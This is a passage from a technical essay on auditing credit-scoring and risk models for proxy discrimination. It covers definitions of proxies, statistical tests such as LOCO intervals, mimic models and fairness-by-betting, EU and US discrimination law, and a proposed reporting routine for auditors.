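The harm a proxy does depends partly on the training records. In the earlier example of biased loan officers, the labels were Z + 0.5W + noise, and sex (W) was unrelated to creditworthiness (Z). Suppose the lender drops sex but keeps a column with variance 1 that has a 0.9 correlation with sex and none with Z. The retrained model gives that column a weight of 0.45, and men still score an average of 0.81 points higher than equally creditworthy women, down from 1 point. If the lender trains on fair outcomes instead, the column gets no weight and the gap disappears.

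Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, found a similar pattern in experiments on seven data sets. They removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and made proxies stronger or weaker. They then measured discrimination on unaltered test data. Underrepresentation did less damage than researchers usually assume, whereas proxies combined with biased labels could do far more.

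### What counts as proxy discrimination

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, breaks the competing definitions into parts. An input has the capacity to be a proxy if it can predict the protected attribute. Two further parts are whether the model uses that input and whether its use leads to different results for different groups. Some legal scholars also require that the model use the input because it predicts the attribute. Capacity alone is a weak basis for an accusation. Tschantz warns that there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag many inputs that have little to do with the attribute overall.

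*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a proxy as an intermediate calculation inside the model that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and has a causal influence on the output. For example, a bank might approve applicants whose zip codes are on a list. If the list contains the mostly white areas, checking it is nearly the same as checking race, so the bank is using a proxy. If the list mixes white and black areas evenly, the check carries no information about race, even though the full zip code does, so the bank isn't using a proxy.

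Race and the result of the calculation must each predict the other. Without this condition, Datta and colleagues argue, the definition would rule out most machine-learned models, because enough inputs taken together can predict almost any protected attribute.

They also describe a bank that hides its proxy by offering loans to people who have little interest in borrowing. In a simple version, half of the applicants in every area are keen to borrow. The bank makes offers to the keen applicants from white areas and to the reluctant ones from black areas, who will probably decline. Both groups get offers at the same rate, so comparing offer rates shows no disparity, but the model still sorts people by a proxy for race. Finding that proxy requires access to the model's internal structure.

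Even then, somebody has to decide whether the use is acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave this to human judgment because business necessity can excuse some proxies.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy discrimination using an intervention that sets the proxy to a new value and lets the change pass through to everything the proxy affects. If the distribution of predictions stays the same for every value, the model doesn't discriminate through that proxy. The paper intervenes on a proxy, such as a name, because it is hard to say what changing a person's race or gender would mean.

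This definition can give the opposite result to a test that alters one column. Suppose that raising the proxy by one unit raises another input by 0.5, and the model gives that input a weight of 2. If the lender deletes the proxy column, the proxy still moves the prediction by 1 through the other input. If the lender keeps the column and gives it a weight of −1, the two effects cancel and the model meets the definition. An auditor who altered only the proxy column would flag this second model and miss the first. Deleting the column is enough if the proxy doesn't affect any other input.

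The auditor needs to know these causal effects, but records alone may not reveal them. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that different causal structures can produce identical data, so no statistic calculated from the data can determine in general whether a protected attribute influences the best predictor by an unacceptable route. This holds even if the auditor has already decided which routes are acceptable.

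### Searching for proxies

Adler and colleagues look for indirect influence without opening the model or retraining it. For a protected attribute with two groups and numerical inputs, their method works as follows:

1. Take one of the other inputs and find each applicant's percentile within their own group.
2. Replace the applicant's value with the midpoint of the two groups' values at that percentile, so that both groups end up with the same distribution.
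3. Do the same for every other input.
4. Run the deployed model on the altered data. The drop in accuracy is the attribute's indirect influence.

This keeps more of what a zip code reveals for other reasons than deleting race and zip code together would.

In the model retrained without sex, with β = γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the method detects what the tests of the named input missed. If income (Z) is bell-shaped with the same spread in both sexes, each man's income value falls by 0.9 and each woman's rises by 0.9. The gap falls from 3.42 to 0, and the mean squared error rises from 1.19 to 4.76.

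But the score can also be high when the other input is useful for predicting repayment. If β = 0 and γ = 1, income affects repayment and sex does not. A model that predicts Z is then as accurate as possible, yet removing the difference between the sexes raises its error from 1 to 1.81. The method shows that the model uses something that differs between men and women, but not whether income is a stand-in for sex or a useful predictor in its own right.

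The method can also miss combinations of columns because it treats one column at a time. If two yes-or-no columns always match for men and always differ for women, the two together reveal everyone's sex. But each column alone can be evenly split between yes and no among both men and women, and the method then leaves both columns unchanged.

In November 2026, a framework appeared that screens inputs before they enter a model. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, flags an input if some range of its values contains a high enough share of one group. The threshold is

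T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is how many times more common those values must be among members than among others. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of all applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would make it much harder to find proxies for small groups.

Looking at separate ranges of an input's values can reveal proxies that can be missed in averages. In one simulation, members of a group were concentrated in a narrow range of an input. They made up about 91% of the people in that range, although the input's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02.

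Sharma also suggests that, instead of removing a flagged input, one can use the other inputs to adjust its values until it no longer reveals the group. In Californian census data, a low level of education revealed membership of one racial category, though only under a much weaker standard of B = 3. Removing education lowered a model's AUC for predicting high income from 0.896 to 0.887. Using an adjusted education column instead avoided between 51% and 89% of that loss across three settings of one adjuster.

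The screen measures how well each input could act as a proxy, not whether the model uses it as one, and it checks inputs separately. In the earlier example of 50 weak proxies, each correlated 0.3 with sex, men make up only about three quarters of the top tenth of any one input. Every input would pass at B = 19, but together they identify an applicant's sex about 99% of the time if the noise is bell-shaped. Sharma acknowledges this limit and suggests auditing outcomes as well. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending platform that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

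### Auditing outcomes

An auditor can also compare results across groups without examining how the model produced them. The main statistical difficulty is that comparing each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to bound the disparities of many groups at once. The bootstrap imitates fresh samples by drawing repeatedly from the audit data with replacement. For each sample, the method calculates how far every group's disparity moves from its original estimate, scales these errors to allow for group size, and records the largest. The 95th percentile of the recorded values gives a margin of error that covers all the groups together in large samples. An auditor can use the resulting bounds to certify that no audited group does worse than some limit. This requires held-out predictions and outcomes,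 but no access to the model.

The method for flagging disparities has a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of false flags. An audit of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, used this method on data from 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. It flagged groups where the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk was at least five percentage points above average, with at most 10% of the flags expected to be wrong.

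Deployed models keep making decisions, and an auditor who repeats an ordinary test every month will eventually get a false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, replace the repeated tests with an imaginary bet. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money and takes one man and one woman at a time. After each pair, the money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result),

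where a result is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the auditor chooses λ before seeing the pair. If both sexes have the same approval rate, the expected multiplier is 1, however the auditor bets. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the auditor can check after every pair and stop as soon as it does.

If the lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the best constant bet is λ = 0.2, and the money reaches 20 after about 300 pairs on average. An auditor has to learn the best bet along the way, which takes longer. On credit-default, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues usually detected unfair models sooner than repeated tests with a correction did. Repeated tests without a correction were sometimes faster, but then gave false alarms more than half the time. The bet can also allow for a tolerated gap, so that a trivial difference doesn't count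 as a violation.

A difference in outcomes isn't enough to identify its cause. Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of Berkeley admissions, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Adjusted for department, women's rate was slightly higher.

In *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) try to separate direct from indirect influence when the auditor has only a list of people in ranked order. They remove from both the ranking and the protected attributes whatever the task-relevant inputs can predict, then measure the dependence that remains. To judge whether it could be chance, they simulate new protected attributes from the task-relevant inputs and recalculate the dependence 1,000 times. A second test checks whether the ranking depends on the protected attributes at all.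 If it does, they call the influence indirect when the dependence disappears once the task-relevant inputs are known, and direct when some remains.

On simulated data, the method detected direct influence reliably. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the protected attribute with random noise in real data, it correctly found nothing, while two of the three rival methods raised false alarms. But calling the remaining dependence "direct" assumes that the auditor has every other input the ranking used. If the ranking also used an unrecorded zip code, the test could mistake a proxy for direct use. Correlated inputs can also hide direct use. Ferrara and colleagues note that when the task-relevant inputs contain all the information in the protected attribute, the test should find no remaining dependence. It would then classify the influence of sex as indirect even in a model that gives sex a large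 weight.

### What the law asks

EU Directives 2000/43/EC, on race, and 2004/113/EC, on sex, prohibit both direct and indirect discrimination in services such as loans. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of race or sex. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

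Testing for direct discrimination resembles asking the output question, and the Finnish tribunal approached the credit score this way. A case of indirect discrimination begins with an outcome audit, but testing the defence that a rule is necessary resembles asking the retraining question about the proxy instead of the protected column. For example, an auditor could retrain the model without zip code and calculate a LOCO interval for the lost accuracy. LOCO gives redundant inputs a low score, which is useful here because a lender can hardly call zip code necessary if its other columns predict repayment just as well.

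The corresponding US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both in employment. Datta and colleagues recount *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a company discriminated against black employees by requiring a high-school diploma that had little to do with the jobs. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. According to the NCLC, a consumer law centre, an executive order of April 2025 directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The order doesn't repeal the statute, so workers can still sue.

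In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognize disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The change took effect on July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act. The ban on disparate treatment remains, according to KPMG, and the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency's supervision now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Under this approach, evidence that a model uses the sex column matters more than evidence of unequal outcomes. Switching the values in that column can show that the model uses it, but not what the lender intended.

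Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to them. EU data law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, added *Article 4a* to the EU AI Act. The article allows providers of high-risk systems, which include those for credit scoring and hiring, to "exceptionally" process special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. DLA Piper, another law firm, lists several conditions that providers must all meet, including that no other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.

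The provision concerns bias likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, so it fits a search for proxies and biased labels better than a test of one column. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028.

### Direct use can be unlawful in itself

Defenders of the named-input question can reply that direct use of a protected attribute may be unlawful even when outcomes are equal. Suppose men have higher incomes than women, with ρ = 0.9, and a lender wants to give both sexes the same average score. It could deploy a model that predicts Z − 0.9W. An audit that compares average scores would then find no difference, but a man would get 1.8 points less than a woman with the same income. An auditor could detect this by switching the recorded sex.

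Even if the lender had good intentions, they aren't always a legal defence. In 1991, Congress also barred US employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

If the lender removes the adjustment and predicts Z alone, switching the recorded sex doesn't change the score, but the average gap between men and women is 1.8 points. In this example, any model that adds up weighted inputs and gives income some weight must fail at least one of the two tests. With a weight of a on sex and b on income, switching sex moves the score by 2a and the average gap is 2(a + 0.9b), so both are zero only if a and b are zero.

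## What an auditor can conclude from an interval

An auditor can seldom choose freely among these tests because each needs different access to the lender's data and model. Another approach, described below, is to train a "mimic model" to imitate the deployed model's recorded scores.

| What the auditor needs | LOCO | Output change | Mimic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and training procedure | Yes | No | No |
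| Each person's real value of W | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fresh cases with known outcomes | Yes | No | No |
| Permission to run the deployed model on altered records | No | Yes | No |
| A file of past scores and inputs | No | No | Yes |

LOCO requires the most cooperation. The lender has to hand over its training records and code, and the auditor needs outcomes for the fresh cases, which can take years for a loan. An auditor measuring output change needs only a way to run the model and applicants' details other than sex, because they enter both values of that input themselves.

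Getting any of this can be difficult. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) describe cases where companies repeatedly delayed or never provided data that they had promised or that the law required. They also warn that a provider can answer an auditor's queries differently from those of real users.

If the deployed model has no W column, as is usual in US lending, the auditor has nothing to remove. An auditor who has W from another source can still train a model with W added and compare the errors. The comparison shows whether W would have helped the lender predict, but not whether the deployed model relies on it.

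### Noise from retraining

The auditor's reduced model will differ from the deployed model in more than the missing column. A neural network starts from random weights and is trained on cases in random order. The lender may also have tuned the settings for the full set of inputs, or trained on an older copy of the records. If the auditor compares the two models directly, all these differences will be counted as the effect of W.

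Paillard and colleagues divide a trained model's shortfall into three parts: the limits of the type of model, chance variation in the training sample, and randomness in the training run. Averaging the predictions of models trained on resampled data reduces the second part, and averaging over random starts reduces the third, but neither removes the first.

The auditor can measure the noise by also retraining the full model many times. Suppose the deployed model has a mean squared error of 1.00 on the held-out cases. Twenty retrained full models average 1.03 and twenty reduced models average 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each set. The reduced models average 0.04 worse than the deployed model, but 0.03 of that difference also appears when the model is retrained with W. The remaining 0.01 is the contribution of W, with a margin of error of about 0.006 from randomness in training.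 Sampling error from the held-out cases adds further uncertainty.

With only one run of each model, the reduced model would have outperformed the full model about a quarter of the time. More held-out cases wouldn't help, because they would only measure the difference between those two runs more precisely.

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with and without race as an input to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted. They took unusual care to control for randomness in training. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, apart from the extra ones for race, and trained on the same batches of cases. They repeated the training 50 times and averaged the predictions. Every run used the same division of the data, so the repeats capture variation from training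 but not from sampling.

If the lender's procedure includes a search for good settings, the auditor should also repeat that search for the reduced model. Otherwise the reduced model uses settings chosen for different inputs, which makes W look more important than it is.

### When the auditor has only recorded scores

An auditor may be unable to retrain or query the model. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, proposed a method for this situation that needs only a file of past cases with their scores, outcomes and some of the inputs. They trained two models of the same transparent type on these cases. The mimic model predicts the deployed model's score, and the outcome model predicts what actually happened. Each model adds up a separate contribution from every input, so the auditor can compare, for example, the contribution of race in one model with its contribution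 in the other.

The method was checked on a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The data had 16 inputs, and the police said the score used eight of them. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex. The outcome model gave them some importance, so the deployed model appears to ignore informative inputs.

The comparison can mislead if the deployed model used inputs that are missing from the file, so Tan and colleagues devised a test for missing inputs. If a missing input affects the score and also helps predict the outcome, both models should make larger errors on the same people, so their errors should be positively correlated. For COMPAS, the 95% interval for this correlation ran from 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores they examined, the intervals all lay between 0 and 0.03.

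Tan and colleagues concluded that the public COMPAS data, collected by the news organization ProPublica, probably lack key inputs. Other evidence fits this conclusion. None of their mimic models had a typical error below 2 points on the ten-point scale, and 3,000 extra cases reduced it only from 2.0 to 1.98. But the test can't detect a missing input that affects the score without helping to predict the outcome, and using such an input is the hardest kind of use to justify.

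Missing inputs also complicate removal tests on these scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, subtracted their estimate of the age component from each COMPAS score, then trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder with and without race. Removing race raised the typical error from 0.506 to 0.520 for boosted trees, and from 0.562 to 0.572 for a linear model. Rudin and colleagues considered these differences small and suggested that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

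Rudin and colleagues argue that an accurate model that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses it, because a model without race can be almost as accurate. This is right, but an accurate model without race doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores it either. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model without race could do well even if COMPAS used race directly. The difference in accuracy between the two models may also not be negligible. For boosted trees it is about 5% of the mean squared error, and the paper gives no interval for it. Rudin and colleagues also had none of the 22 questionnaire items behind two parts of the score, one on work and education and the other on substance abuse. Race could stand in for those items in their models even if COMPAS never used it.

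### When the model changes after the audit

An audit describes the model as it was when it was audited. Ajarra and Basu (2026) note in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a full audit can take several months, and that the owner may want to change the model in the meantime. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

Ajarra and Basu ask which model updates would leave the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions unchanged. The model's owner tells the auditor what kinds of model it might switch to, and the auditor looks for models of those kinds with the same gap as the current one. The more flexible the permitted models, the more cases the auditor needs, and with unlimited flexibility no number is enough. In one experiment, they replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With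 1,000 cases, the error in the estimated gap was about 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS data and 0.8 on student records.

A guarantee about the average gap between men and women doesn't rule out reliance on W. The score Z − 0.9W, for example, had no such gap but still penalized men. A routine update can also change how a model uses W. A lasso that drops the sex column this month may select it again next month, when the lender retrains it on newer records. An auditor could keep a fixed set of test applications and repeat the swap on every new version with little effort. Repeating LOCO would require new training runs and newly observed outcomes.

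### Three possible results

Suppose the auditor has a 95% interval for the mean excess error and has allowed for retraining noise. The auditor has also set a margin in advance, the largest loss of accuracy they will treat as negligible.

| Interval | What the auditor may conclude | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly above zero | W improves the predictions of models trained this way | W adds information that the other inputs lack |
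| Includes zero, upper end above the margin | The test is inconclusive | W makes no difference |
| Includes zero, upper end below the margin | Retraining without W would cost less accuracy than the margin | The deployed model ignores W |
| Wholly below zero | Models trained without W predict these cases better | The deployed model ignores W |

An interval above zero is the clearest result, because it means that the full model, which had W, predicts better than the reduced one. If the full model is the deployed model, the interval is good evidence that the deployed model uses W, and a swap can confirm this. But the result may reflect the limits of the training procedure, as in the example where W is Z² and a linear procedure can't square Z. An auditor also can't tell from the interval whether using W is lawful or whom it harms.

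When the interval includes zero, there are several possible explanations. The model may ignore W, or another input may replace it in the reduced model. There may be too few cases to detect a difference in accuracy. The model may also use W in a way that doesn't make its predictions more accurate, for example if somebody had set the points for sex by hand.

An interval below zero can arise because the extra column gave the procedure more noise to fit, or because W carried a bias from the training labels that the fresh outcomes don't share. In both cases, the full model uses W.

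*Nomogram for postoperative pathological stratification* reports a model of cancer spread fitted to 212 patients. Removing age raised the point estimate of the model's AUC from 0.839 to 0.842. Yet age had an odds ratio of 0.84 in the full model, where 1 would mean no effect, so changing a patient's age would have changed the prediction.

Fisher and colleagues found the same disagreement when they predicted COMPAS scores. A model retrained without race and sex had 0.94 times the error of the full model, so removing the two columns seemed to help. But shuffling those columns multiplied the full model's error by 1.09. They also estimated how much reliance was possible among all models of the same type that predicted nearly as well, and their interval ran from 1.00, which means no reliance, to 1.73.

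Some researchers act on a negative estimate without asking how uncertain it is. In the fertility study *Associations of lipid metabolic parameters with cumulative live birth rate*, removing age raised the validation AUC from 0.748 to 0.756, and the final model omits age and two other inputs. The 95% interval for the full model's AUC ran from 0.639 to 0.857. An interval for the difference would probably be narrower, because both models predict the same patients, but without that interval an auditor can't tell whether the 0.008 increase is more than chance.

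### Testing against a margin

To show that W's contribution is negligible, the auditor has to reverse the usual test. The null hypothesis is now that removing W raises the error by at least the margin. The auditor rejects it at the 5% level if

Δ̄ + 1.645 × s/√m

is below the margin.

In the earlier example with m = 1,000 held-out cases, the average excess error Δ̄ was 0.03 and the standard deviation s was 0.4, so this upper bound is 0.051. The auditor can conclude that the contribution is negligible with a margin of 0.06 but not with a margin of 0.05, even though the contribution is significantly above zero in both cases. An auditor who chose the margin after seeing the data could therefore get either result.

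The number of cases also has to be fixed in advance. For 80% power, the auditor needs about

6.18 × s² / (margin − true importance)².

With a margin of 0.05 and s = 0.4, an auditor needs about 400 cases to show that the importance is below the margin if its true value is zero, but about 2,470 if it is 0.03. A small sample usually gives an inconclusive result, so a lender gains nothing by supplying too few cases. A lender would gain from doing so under the ordinary test, where "not significant" can be taken as evidence that the model does not rely on the input.

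If the target is population importance, the upper bound has to be raised, because the ordinary interval can fail near zero. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proposes adding c/√n, where n is the number of cases, and shows that the bound is then valid in large samples for any positive constant c. The auditor therefore also has to choose c beforehand. In the example, c = 0.1 would raise the bound from 0.051 to 0.054, and c = 0.5 would raise it to 0.067.

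*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) applies a margin to gaps in error rates between groups rather than to LOCO. The system helps decide whether a health insurer will approve a treatment in advance. The published figures imply a margin of 5 percentage points. After adjustment for sex, the interval for the gap between age groups ran from −1.03 to 1.49, well within the margin. After adjustment for race, it ran from −1.12 to 5.51, so the evaluation couldn't rule out a gap larger than 5 points.

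### Why a small upper bound may not reassure

If the upper bound for W is 0.05 and the margin is higher, the auditor can say that the lender would lose little accuracy by dropping the sex column. In the two-input example, the importance is β²(1 − ρ²), so β² can be as large as 0.05/(1 − ρ²). Switching an applicant's sex changes the prediction by 2β, which can therefore be as large as 2√(0.05/(1 − ρ²)).

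| Correlation ρ | Largest β² | Largest change from switching sex |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The same bound therefore rules out a large effect of sex when ρ = 0 but allows a very large one when ρ = 0.99. With many other inputs, R², the share of the variance in W that they explain, replaces ρ². In the earlier example of 50 weak proxies, the limit on β² would be about 0.3.

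The auditor has to estimate R², and a poor model of W makes that estimate too low, which makes the estimated limit on β² too tight.

An auditor could instead try to collect enough data for a tighter bound. To show that switching sex moves the prediction by no more than 0.2, they need to show that β² is at most 0.01. This requires an upper bound on the LOCO importance of at most 0.0019 at ρ = 0.9, or 0.0002 at ρ = 0.99. Switching the entry in the deployed model is far easier, and also safer, because this calculation assumes that the model has learned the best weights.

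### Published tests on race, sex and age

Researchers seem to rarely publish confidence intervals for the accuracy lost by removing race, sex or age from a model. They more often report the accuracy of the models with and without the input side by side.

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) uses data on 33,796 released prisoners to predict six kinds of rearrest. Adding race to eight types of model changed the AUC by at most 1.7% in 47 of the 48 comparisons, and by 3.8% in the other. The other inputs predicted race much better than chance, though far from perfectly, so redundancy may partly explain why most of the changes were so small.

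*Predicting Care Needs in Community-Dwelling Older Adults Using Explainable Machine Learning* reports a similar test, in which the model was retrained without each of its ten strongest predictors in turn. Removing age lowered the AUC the most, but only by 0.005. The study attributes the small changes to overlap among the inputs and doesn't treat them as evidence that the inputs are weak.

The hospital study by Licoppe and colleagues is the most informative of these tests because it also reports results for each group. It covers 376,211 emergency visits, 112,864 of them held out. Including race made almost no difference to the overall measures. The AUC was 0.8381 without race and 0.8388 with it, and the accuracy was 0.7675 either way.

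Adding race nevertheless lowered the predicted chance of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. The share of admitted patients that the model identified fell from 53.5% to 43.2% among Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% among Hispanic patients.

The total number of errors hardly changed because two large effects nearly cancelled. For Black patients, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions than the model without it, but made about 774 fewer false predictions of admission. A LOCO interval for the change in the share of wrong decisions would have been close to zero, although including race changed many predictions for these patients.

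The study has two weaknesses as a test of reliance. Some patients had visits in both the training and the held-out data, so the held-out cases weren't fully independent. The outcome was also a decision by hospital staff, so a model could score well by reproducing their biases, as the lender's model trained on biased ratings could.

Removing race from a model doesn't always help minority patients. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports an overall AUC of 0.75 with or without race and ethnicity, but including them made the AUC vary less between groups. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* describes screening models in which removing race hardly changed the overall results. But among people who went on to develop lung cancer, fewer African Americans and more Hispanic Americans would have qualified for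 screening.

### A reporting routine

These results suggest that an auditor shouldn't report a LOCO interval for W alone. A fuller report would take five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, fix the loss, the choice of mean or median, the margin, the number of retraining runs and the number of held-out cases, allowing for the larger samples that correlated inputs require.
2. Train a model to predict W from the other inputs, and report how well it does on held-out cases.
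3. Retrain the full and reduced models several times, and report the LOCO interval for W along with the variation between runs.
4. Do the same after removing W together with its main proxies.
5. Switch W in the deployed model and report the output change, with separate figures for each group and for plausible and implausible records.

The second step helps the auditor judge how far to trust a small score in the third. If the other inputs predict W poorly and the upper bound is below the margin, the procedure probably gains little from W. If they predict W well, the auditor also needs the last two steps. A high score in the fourth step shows that W and its proxies matter for accuracy as a group, but it doesn't show how much the deployed model relies on each one.

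Suppose two lenders have the same past records, with β = γ = 1 and ρ = 0.99. The first deploys the full model, W + Z, and the second deploys the reduced model, 1.99Z. The first four steps give the same results for both lenders. Income explains 98% of the variance in sex, the LOCO importance of sex is 0.02, and the importance of the two inputs together is 3.98. Only the last step distinguishes the lenders. For an applicant with an income of Z = 1, the first lender's score is 0 for a woman and 2 for a man, while the second lender's score is 1.99 for either sex.
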